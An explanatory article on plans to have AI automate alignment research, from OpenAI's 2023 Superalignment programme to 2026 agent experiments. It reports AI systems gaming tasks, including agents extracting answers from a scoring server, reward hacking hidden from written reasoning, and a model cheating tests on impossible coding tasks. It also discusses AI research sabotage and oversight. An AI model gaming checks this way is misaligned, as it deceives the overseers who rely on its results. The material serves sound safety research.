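# How the pace of AI progress affects plans for aligning AI

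## The 2023 plan to have AI do alignment research, and how it depends on AI progress

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work directly. An aligned system is not necessarily competent or moral. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out that an aligned system may still be too stupid to succeed at its task, and that one that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Much of the field's concern is with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system.

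Several leading plans for aligning AI would give much of the research to AI systems themselves, so they depend on how fast those systems improve. If progress is slow, no model may be good enough to do the research, and if it is fast, superintelligence may arrive before the research is finished. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023, described such a plan in some detail and said how he would interpret either outcome.

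### Why researchers want help from AI

In 2023 developers aligned language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. The method works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. About two weeks after OpenAI announced the team, Leike told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes humans would find, whereas developers want it to avoid all mistakes. A reviewer who overlooks a security hole in a long program rewards the code that contains it, and the accumulated feedback amounts to a record of which bugs reviewers catch and which they miss. Leike also said that "humans don't scale with AI progress", meaning that reviewers do not improve as models do.

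There are also few people to do the work. Transformer gives an estimate that about 100 people were researching catastrophic AI risk full-time when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about 600 by 2025. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls human researchers "slow, and scarce" and describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them handle the next systems. He is most frightened by scenarios in which AI labour drives the capabilities loop at full speed while safety work still depends on human labour. In those scenarios, people won't finish the safety work in time unless there turns out to be little of it or developers hold back.

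### From a blog post to the Superalignment team

The plan began as a smaller proposal. In March 2022, Leike published a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, about "a minimal viable product for alignment", borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. He thought humans might not be able to find a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. Building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research seemed more modest, and that system could help align a more capable successor.

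He later told Wiblin that researchers only have to align the next generation of model, which he called GPT-N+1, rather than superintelligence. If humans can do that, a virtual researcher as smart as those humans should be able to do it too. Once they have aligned the virtual researcher, they can therefore have it work on aligning the following generation, and so on. At each step they must be confident enough in the new system to rely on its research.

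OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, turned the idea into a programme for a new team, which aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", by mid-2027. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, and that existing alignment techniques would not scale to it. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research with little human labour. To align that system, the team would first develop a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge, using other AI systems to help with evaluation. It would then search the resulting model for problematic behaviour and internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether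 its techniques detected them.

OpenAI also promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date, to be spent over the four years. Leike told Wiblin that the total counted both what the company could already use and what it had on order. The compute was central to the plan because it was to replace staff. The team had about 20 people, and Leike did not expect it to pass 100 before the deadline. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan for the AXRP podcast that July, he spoke instead of "millions of virtual people". He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If human time is the limit, automating 99% of the work multiplies output by about 100, and automating 99.9% multiplies it by about 1,000.

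Leike sorted those tasks into two groups. Some are ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results. He expected the industry to automate these in any case. The rest are specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight, or what to do next when experts disagree about the most promising direction. He saw automating this second group as his team's job.

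The plan depended on AI progress because an automated alignment researcher has to be smart enough to do the work. Its developers also have to get it to do the work honestly. Leike told Filan that he was working only on the honesty, because plenty of others were already making models smarter and he was sure they would succeed. He told Wiblin that he wanted to be "agnostic" about when automated research would become possible, and to be ready when it did. The plan's most important input, smarter models, would therefore come from outside the team, on a schedule that the team did not set or want to speed up.

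### The timetable and what could upset it

Leike gave Filan a timetable by working back from the deadline. Within two years, by mid-2025, the team should have a good sense of which techniques would align the automated researcher, and should have broken the problem down enough that mostly engineering remained. Within three years, the automated researcher should be mostly done, "assuming the capabilities are there". The team would spend the fourth year using it to work out how to align superintelligence.

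Leike told Wiblin that the four-year deadline was a middle ground, chosen without knowing how much time there would be. He described it as ambitious but said the team thought it could meet it. He told Filan that he also wanted results that would still be useful if AI improved very quickly.

Leike then considered what would happen if AI progress slowed a lot. The team might have no model that is good at any of the really useful alignment research tasks. His team had already tried "a whole bunch" to get such work out of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and found it "just not very useful" because it was not smart enough. If that were still true four years later, the project would overrun, but "for the best reasons", because "the problem isn't as urgent" and there would therefore be more time to solve it.

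Leike said only that the team would have to adapt its plan if superintelligence instead looked likely to arrive in less than four years.

Leike treated the two cases very differently. In his view, if progress is slow, the plan stays the same and the deadline moves back, which does little harm. This assumes that a model too weak to help with alignment is also too weak to be dangerous, an assumption Leike did not defend at that point. Earlier in the interview, when Filan suggested that the skills an alignment researcher needs might themselves be dangerous, Leike had said that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question.

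Fast progress calls for a new plan, but Leike did not say what it would be. He came closest in another part of the conversation, where he said it was reasonably likely that AI would at some point improve very rapidly, much as game-playing systems such as AlphaGo had improved week over week. He said a good way to keep up would be to have automated alignment researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. This would work only for a team that already had such researchers and trusted them. By his timetable, that meant mid-2026 at the earliest, so the plan would have lacked its main tool if progress had suddenly accelerated before then.

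The plan might also leave less time to carry it out. A system good enough to do alignment research could presumably do machine learning research too, and so speed up the arrival of its successors. Leike gave Filan three replies to this concern. First, large training runs take months, during which the system remains available for alignment work. Second, it is unclear how many easy efficiency gains are left to find. Third, the alignment community is much smaller than the capabilities community, so it gains more if automation benefits both equally. The smaller group does gain more in proportion if both receive the same amount of AI labour, but if AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, the ratio between the groups stays the same. The outcome therefore depends largely on how a company divides its compute, which is one reason the 20% pledge mattered.

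Filan also asked what would happen if capable models arrived on schedule but the alignment techniques were late. Leike answered that the team would tell the public it had missed its goal, then ask whether it could get more time or whether its approach had been misguided. He worried most about a situation in which experts are fairly sure, but not quite sure, that a system is aligned, while each week of delay costs the company an enormous sum. Filan added that delay would also set back safety if the system being held back could have been doing alignment research, and Leike agreed.

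Even so, Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. A play-money prediction market that Filan cited stood at 15%, but that was for success within four years, which Leike noted could be much harder.

### Alignment MVP and hand-off

Carlsmith adopted Leike's term "alignment MVP" but defined it more strictly, as AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike's 2022 version only had to be aligned well enough to accelerate the research. The difference matters for timing because a system can help substantially well before it matches top experts at every task. A slowdown that rules out an MVP in Carlsmith's sense might therefore still allow one in Leike's.

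Carlsmith argues for aiming at an MVP partly because building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP and then have its help with the rest. But they might be able to build an MVP and still be unable to align superintelligence on their own. He allows that both routes might fail, and suggests that automated research could then still produce evidence of the danger and so help justify not building superintelligence at all.

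Hand-off, also Carlsmith's term, is the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that automated alignment research is safe and good. A laboratory can have an alignment MVP, which concerns what the AI can safely do, without having reached hand-off. Carlsmith gives the example of a research process that runs entirely on AI labour while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. The people do not normally slow the work down, but its safety still depends on them. In principle, this could remain true even when the AI researchers are well above human level.

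Leike talked about handing tasks off to AI, but he did not propose hand-off in this sense. He expected people to keep doing the last 1% or 0.1% of the work, and he told Filan that humans should "always stay in the loop somehow", even long after they could no longer understand everything the systems did.

### The team's end and the plan's successors

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised compute. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One source said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, or whether it would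 come evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked him and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

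OpenAI dissolved the team a year before the first date in Leike's timetable, for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI progress. Because nobody tried the plan on its original terms, it will be only weak evidence about whether the approach could have worked if superintelligence alignment remains unsolved in mid-2027.

Work on the approach continued after the team ended. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival developer, where according to Transformer he still hopes to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its makers and that they trust more than themselves to do it. In January 2026 he conceded that the field was still working "on easy mode", since models were not yet really superhuman. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) considers whether language models could help to align themselves, so that alignment keeps up with models that already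 contribute to building their successors. In August 2026 Anthropic called such automation increasingly important as AI begins to build itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement when introducing the idea. Transformer reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say their models already contribute to their own development. In Transformer's judgment, AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to pass safety work to AI once it can improve itself.

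OpenAI's current goal is broader than the one it set in 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the company's announcement that it has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The automated researcher is meant for AI research in general, with safety and security tools among the expected products. OpenAI has also softened what it means by the target. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a June 2026 post by Altman and chief researcher Jakub Pachocki, who expect AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. They also proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, so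 that alignment has time to keep pace.

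## What it means for a model to be useful for alignment research

Leike was concerned that if AI progress slowed down, no model would be good enough to help with alignment research. Whether a model is good enough depends on the task. A model might write sound code for an experiment but be bad at choosing which experiment to run next. Leike expected models' skills to be uneven. He told Filan that the language models of 2023 were far better than people at translation and at recalling facts, but worse at arithmetic. He pictured his team handing over one type of task after another to models, while people spent more of their time on what the models could not yet do.

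Each kind of alignment research therefore has its own usefulness threshold, the capability level at which models substantially speed up that kind of work. Whether a model is too weak to help depends on the task. If AI progress stopped, models could be well above the threshold for writing code but still below the one for choosing research directions.

The threshold also depends on how much effort people put into a particular use. Carlsmith distinguishes models that cannot do expert-level alignment research from models that could, but whose developers fail to get them to do it. The developers may not have built the right tools around the model or worked out how to train it for the task. They may also lack data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. If a model seems too weak only because it lacks this preparation, people could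 make it more useful even after its general capabilities stopped improving.

### Which tasks general AI progress will automate

Leike expected the industry to automate machine learning engineering anyway, so the separate effort would go into choosing and judging research directions. He told Filan that good help with these choices would be especially valuable because alignment was "still so vague and confusing".

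Leike did not think a model needed long-term goals to help with alignment research. People could give it small, self-contained jobs, such as reading a new paper and suggesting follow-up experiments, and then fit the results together. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without keeping the larger aim in mind. Leike replied that developers could describe the aim in the model's instructions. They could train the model by rewarding suggestions that a person thought better than their own ideas, without waiting years to see whether the project succeeded. He accepted that a model trained this way might be less capable than it could have been. A less capable chatbot would lose customers, but a model that does alignment research only has to be more useful than hiring more people. This training judges research by a person's immediate impression, so its success depends on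 how good that impression is.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives a more detailed account of what makes a task easy to automate. He lists five properties: how cheaply people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the work has to combine. These tend to go together, and he uses them to sort alignment research into four categories:

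- **Specified execution**, such as running an existing set of tests on a new model.
- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
- **Formalisation**, such as defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model behaving well in training while pursuing other aims) precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing.
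- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing at all.

In March 2026 Africa expected AI to take over nearly all specified execution within 6 to 12 months. For formalisation, he expected a roughly twofold improvement from using AI as a sparring partner, and no step change within 18 months. He had several converging sources of evidence for the first forecast but called his quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin". He also thought the outlook for formalisation could change abruptly. For instance, if someone found a quick way to derive testable predictions from a proposed definition, much of formalisation would become ordinary technical work.

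Leike has come to a similar view of where the difficulty lies. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post, he wrote that "fuzzy tasks like applying research taste" might hold the field back, even as models took on more of the other work.

### How researchers check each kind of work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, they mainly check whether a precise measure improved. An example in alignment is reducing how often a model reward-hacks, which means cheating to get a good score instead of doing the task.

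Normal science involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the proposed explanation fits other data. Researchers can still settle many disagreements by making new predictions and testing them. Carlsmith's examples include a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept reward-hacking but stopped revealing its intention. Other researchers can repeat such an experiment, vary it and test rival explanations.

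In conceptual research, people have to rely on thinking and arguing because no experiment or proof can settle the question in time. Carlsmith gives the example of the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to make AI safer through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Models at the time were too weak for a useful test. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the available tests, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

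Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work. People have a good record of evaluating research in physics and biology, and alignment researchers have some advantages over physicists and biologists because they can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. He is much less confident about conceptual work. Philosophers and futurists have long disagreed about basic questions, which suggests that thinking hard about a claim is a weak way of checking it. But he notes that by 2025 models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and that conceptual work might be easier to automate in one respect, because it doesn't require waiting for experiments.

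He also thinks that automated empirical researchers could help with the conceptual part by testing ways of checking it. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce those results with the model's help. If a method of supervision lets the physicists do so reliably, that is some evidence that it would also help people judge alignment research beyond their own expertise. The evidence is indirect, because alignment researchers, unlike string theorists, often disagree about what counts as good work in their field.

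Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (November 2026) defines empirical alignment research more narrowly than Carlsmith does, as designing and running experiments once researchers know what they are aiming for. It classes designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, although this is often the hardest part of an empirical project. Automating empirical research is therefore a smaller achievement under this definition, since people would still have to decide what to measure.

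Cotton-Barratt says that automating empirical work needs nearly the same capabilities as automating research that makes AI more powerful. He therefore sees little reason for alignment researchers to speed this up, and would prefer that they prepare better measures for the automated experiments to use. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable sign of progress. He suggests collecting training data, writing software that guides models through research problems, and building benchmarks for conceptual skill.

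Cotton-Barratt adds a category that the other schemes leave out, called direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned. For example, an AI system might audit the data used to train another model, or supervise that model during training. He compares this work to engineering, and empirical research to science. To automate direct alignment work, developers need set-ups in which AI labour can do these jobs, and training data that improves a model's judgement about them.

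Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers might become better at direct alignment work, which means training aligned systems, than at measuring how aligned those systems are. If developers then followed an alignment score instead of their best understanding of the training process, a model that raised the score could make the real outcome worse. He thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, and that automating the other two kinds of work is mainly a way to keep AI systems safe until that happens.

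### How much partial automation speeds up research

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours. If AI takes over 90 of those hours and people spend no time on that part, they have 10 hours left, so the same staff can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. In general, if a share *a* of the work no longer takes any human time, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *a*). That is 10 times at 90%, and Leike's figures of 100 and 1,000 times at 99% and 99.9%. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors.

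The share is measured in human time, not in number of tasks. Automating 99 of a project's 100 tasks speeds it up tenfold, not a hundredfold, if the remaining task used to take a tenth of people's time. This could easily happen in alignment, where a few difficult decisions may take up much of a senior researcher's time. The formula gives only an upper limit on the speed-up, because it ignores time spent waiting for computing power or for experiments to finish.

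Checking the AI's work lowers the limit a great deal. If checking takes a share *c* of the original human time, the limit becomes 1/(1 − *a* + *c*). When that share is 20%, research can go at most 5 times as fast, even if AI does everything else.

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Limit with no checking | Limit if checking takes 1% of original human time | Limit if checking takes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
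| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 4.8 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 91 times | 5 times |

If checking takes 20% of the time the work originally took, a model that can do 99.9% of the work is only about one and a half times as useful as one that can do 90%. Past a certain point, smarter models add little unless people also find faster ways to check their work. The hundredfold or thousandfold increase Leike hopes for requires checking to take 1% of the original time or less.

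### Whether research is easier to evaluate than to produce

Leike's plan assumes that checking can be reliable and take little effort. He told Filan that evaluating alignment research is "fundamentally easier" than doing it, though still not easy. A researcher can recognise a clever idea and a convincing experiment in a paper without having been able to come up with either. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discussed the counterexample of a signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate, but he claimed that evaluation is easier in academic research, including alignment.

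If he is right, developers could have a model write thousands of proposals and keep the ones that look best, but those may not be the ones that work. Suppose a model could write a million different proposals that would satisfy a given reviewer, and a thousand of them would work. A reviewer who picks one of the million at random has a one in a thousand chance of picking one that works, and generating more proposals does not improve the odds. The reviewer needs another way to tell which of the persuasive proposals work.

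By itself, this argument would also count against human research, because most of the persuasive proposals a person could conceivably write would be flawed too. Science works anyway, partly because human researchers are usually trying to find a good proposal and not just one that will pass review. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an employer checking code for bugs. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss a bug that someone has hidden on purpose, so the employer also relies on knowing something about the employee. People know less about AI systems than about employees, so they have to learn more from reading the work itself.

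Supporters of automation can reply that humans would face the same problem without AI. If people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal, they will not know which human proposal to adopt either. This is a fair objection to expecting human researchers to solve alignment unaided. Still, as Carlsmith notes, it shows only that people would need to be able to evaluate other humans' research. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval pushes it to exploit weaknesses in their judgment more than a colleague normally would.

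*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), develops this objection in detail. It sets aside the possibility that models deliberately sabotage research. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

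They give several reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. One is the weakness Leike saw in RLHF, which does not correct mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, a model might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test. Reviewers may also have to check far more work than before, and some arguments about superintelligence may be too difficult for any human to follow.

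Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that reviewers can focus only on a few obviously fuzzy tasks. An AI system that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to interpret what happens. The code can run perfectly even if these decisions are poor, so checking that the job was finished takes much less effort than checking whether it was done well.

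To show that models already produce misleading work, they cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. They acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. The figure supports their claim that models will cut corners under pressure, but it is not evidence that reviewers would be fooled. They predict that this will happen on harder tasks, and the most serious consequence would be a dangerous system that everyone wrongly believed to be safe.

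Most sciences survive poor judgement because later experiments expose it. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's Alignment Team, argues that alignment may lack this safeguard. Capabilities researchers can test a doubtful idea by checking whether it improves performance. The most direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence would be to deploy a superintelligence aligned with that method and see whether it caused a catastrophe. Researchers must instead use safer tests and judge how much those tests reveal. The note leaves open whether any alignment tasks have feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

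Leike's answer to weak human judgement is scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people evaluate difficult work. In the simplest version, one model writes code and another critiques it. A person who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once the critique points it out. Filan worried that developers might accidentally train the second model to write critiques that merely sound good. People using those critiques would then train the next model to sound better still. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main things researchers had to work out.

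Leike proposed measuring the problem by planting flaws. Researchers add a hard-to-spot error to a piece of work and count how often reviewers with AI help notice it. They also train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare its accuracy with how often the model's critiques mention the flaw. If the copy usually picks out the flawed version but the critiques rarely mention the error, the model has information that is not reaching the reviewer. The test works even on questions that experts cannot answer, provided the planted flaw really makes the work worse. Filan pressed Leike on that condition, and Leike conceded that he should not have called the result "ground truth".

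AI assistance also helps less when the reviewer knows too little. Leike described early experiments in which people who could not program used an assistant to look for problems in code, but did not know what to ask. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones may not avoid this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, will still need expert judgement. They think the method helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research.

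Leike's premise that research is easier to evaluate than to produce is most convincing for work with a sound measure of success, and reasonable for experiments that others can repeat. It is weakest for conceptual research, where reviewers have little to go on except the argument itself. Even where the premise is true, evaluation can still be too slow. If judging a piece of research takes half as long as producing it, people can evaluate at most twice as much as they could produce. Rejecting a good proposal wastes some computing power, whereas accepting a bad one could mean deploying a misaligned system, so it is acceptable for reviewers to reject many good ideas but to miss very few serious flaws.

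### From assistant to alignment MVP

At the low end of usefulness, a model is an assistant that drafts code, summarises results or suggests experiments. A researcher reads what it produces and decides what to use. It can make frequent mistakes and still save time if they are easy to spot. The gains are modest because people remain involved in every task. For example, an assistant that saves half of a researcher's time doubles that researcher's output.

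A more capable model can work on measurable tasks by itself. People give it a goal and a way to measure success, and it designs, runs and revises the experiments, as in Anthropic's work with automated researchers. Such a model could do an enormous amount of empirical work, but people would still have to choose the measure, notice when the model had found a way to cheat it, and decide what the results meant for more capable systems. The research could then go only as fast as people did these jobs. A flaw in the measure would also do more harm than before, because it would affect every experiment that relied on that measure.

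An alignment MVP, in Carlsmith's sense, can also do the conceptual work, so it no longer depends on people to supply good questions. People may still need to check its answers, and as long as they do, the time spent checking will limit how much the research can speed up. In January 2026, Leike expected the automated researcher to emerge through many small improvements to existing models. If so, no single release will mark the point at which AI becomes useful for alignment.

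## What models have contributed to alignment research, from GPT-4 to 2026

In July 2023 Leike judged GPT-4 too weak to be much use for alignment research. That judgement no longer holds for research with a sound measure of success. In two experiments in 2026, Claude models devised and tested training methods that scored higher than any produced by the human researchers in the comparison. The judgement still fits the models tested on open-ended research questions, which can run the experiments but have produced papers that experts rejected. Hardly anyone has tested models on conceptual research, and the little evidence available is not encouraging.

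### Early attempts

In May 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Leike used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A neuron is a small unit inside the network that outputs a number, called its activation, for each piece of text it processes. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to, such as references to films. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The team scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

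The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, which would have taken people far too long. Most of the descriptions scored badly, though more than 1,000 of them, or roughly 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Descriptions written by people also scored badly, so part of the problem may be the assumption that a short phrase can describe a neuron. GPT-4 could therefore already do a research chore on a large scale, as long as people had designed every step.

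Models were much less help with ideas than with programming. In 2024 a safety researcher complained on a forum that the best models produced "garbage" when asked about technical safety work. The researcher's own field was close to mathematical philosophy and involved turning informal ideas into formal ones. The researcher found the same models useful for programming, because someone could keep pointing out errors until the code worked. On safety questions, the models mostly agreed with the researcher's points and repeated them, and their attempts at careful reasoning were usually wrong. This was one person's impression, mainly of Claude models older than Claude 3. A commenter thought a shortage of training data might explain the poor results on conceptual work, but added that many safety researchers also do a lot of ordinary machine learning and mathematics.

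### Nine agents and one research problem

Anthropic's experiment of April 2026 gave models a real research problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision. It imitates a future in which people have to train models smarter than themselves. A weak model plays the part of the human teacher and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. A stronger model learns from those labels, and the researchers look for ways to make it better than its teacher. They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

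share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model scores when it learns from correct labels. A share of 0 means the strong model only matches its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the best possible score despite the teacher's mistakes.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues used a small open model with about 0.5 billion parameters to teach another with about 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the aim was to close the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, proposing ideas,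 writing code, training models, sending predictions to a scoring server and posting their findings to a shared forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible score were 80%, the human result would be 64.6% and the agents' result 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, far more than two people can in a week, and the people were tuning existing methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set worked as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could therefore choose between methods by their test scores, which tends to inflate the best result.

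Tests on other data give a better idea of what the agents had found. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues write in their fuller account that it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, less than the best method. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model and that a richer way of questioning it might work. A single attempt with one method is little evidence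 about whether the agents' other ideas would transfer, but it does show that a large gain on small models can disappear on a commercial one.

The agents also tried to game the task. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On code, another ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Some agents trained the same model many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest version. Others extracted the correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

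None of the authors had foreseen any of these tricks, but they report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's premise that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, at least when the methods are as easy to understand as these. The hard part was designing a task whose score could be trusted.

The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could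 run a small experiment first and then decide what to do next.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten ways models misbehave: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. They chose failures that already had public benchmarks, partly as a safety precaution, because Bowkis and colleagues had warned that errors in hard-to-judge research may go undetected.

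For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They began with a literature survey prepared by other agents. Each agent then chose a method and described it in a short paper. The system froze the paper before any results came in so that the agent could not change its explanation to fit them. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the code used no benchmark data and did not copy answers from a stronger model. The agent could train for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to test each method, and it then posted the score for the other agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

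The score for each benchmark is the share of the original model's gap to a perfect result that the new method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark therefore scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

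Scores rose for all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improved models also behaved better in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. In separate week-long runs, 12 agents per model reduced all ten failures at once in open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

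These improvements are partial. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In the comparisons they reported, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy. Removing the shared forum lowered that figure by about six percentage points, and removing the literature survey lowered it by about nine. They ran each condition only once, so these differences are only suggestive.

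#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

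The researchers and the agents worked under different conditions. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could revise their methods. Their result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of that many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the method works. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. A researcher who could run 150 experiments might have done much better, but at a much higher cost, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents are better researchers, only that they can find a larger number of promising methods than people can, for people to refine.

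A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although different starting points had helped a lot in the April experiment. The August agents all began by reading a survey of known methods, which may have made further suggestions less valuable. Those methods came from human papers, so the result does not show that the agents could have managed without human ideas.

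The agents relied heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods extended published work by training the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Chen and colleagues also ran agents restricted to methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. In the Petri tests, the winning method under this rule did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Trying many variations of known techniques seems to be enough to make progress on well-studied failures.

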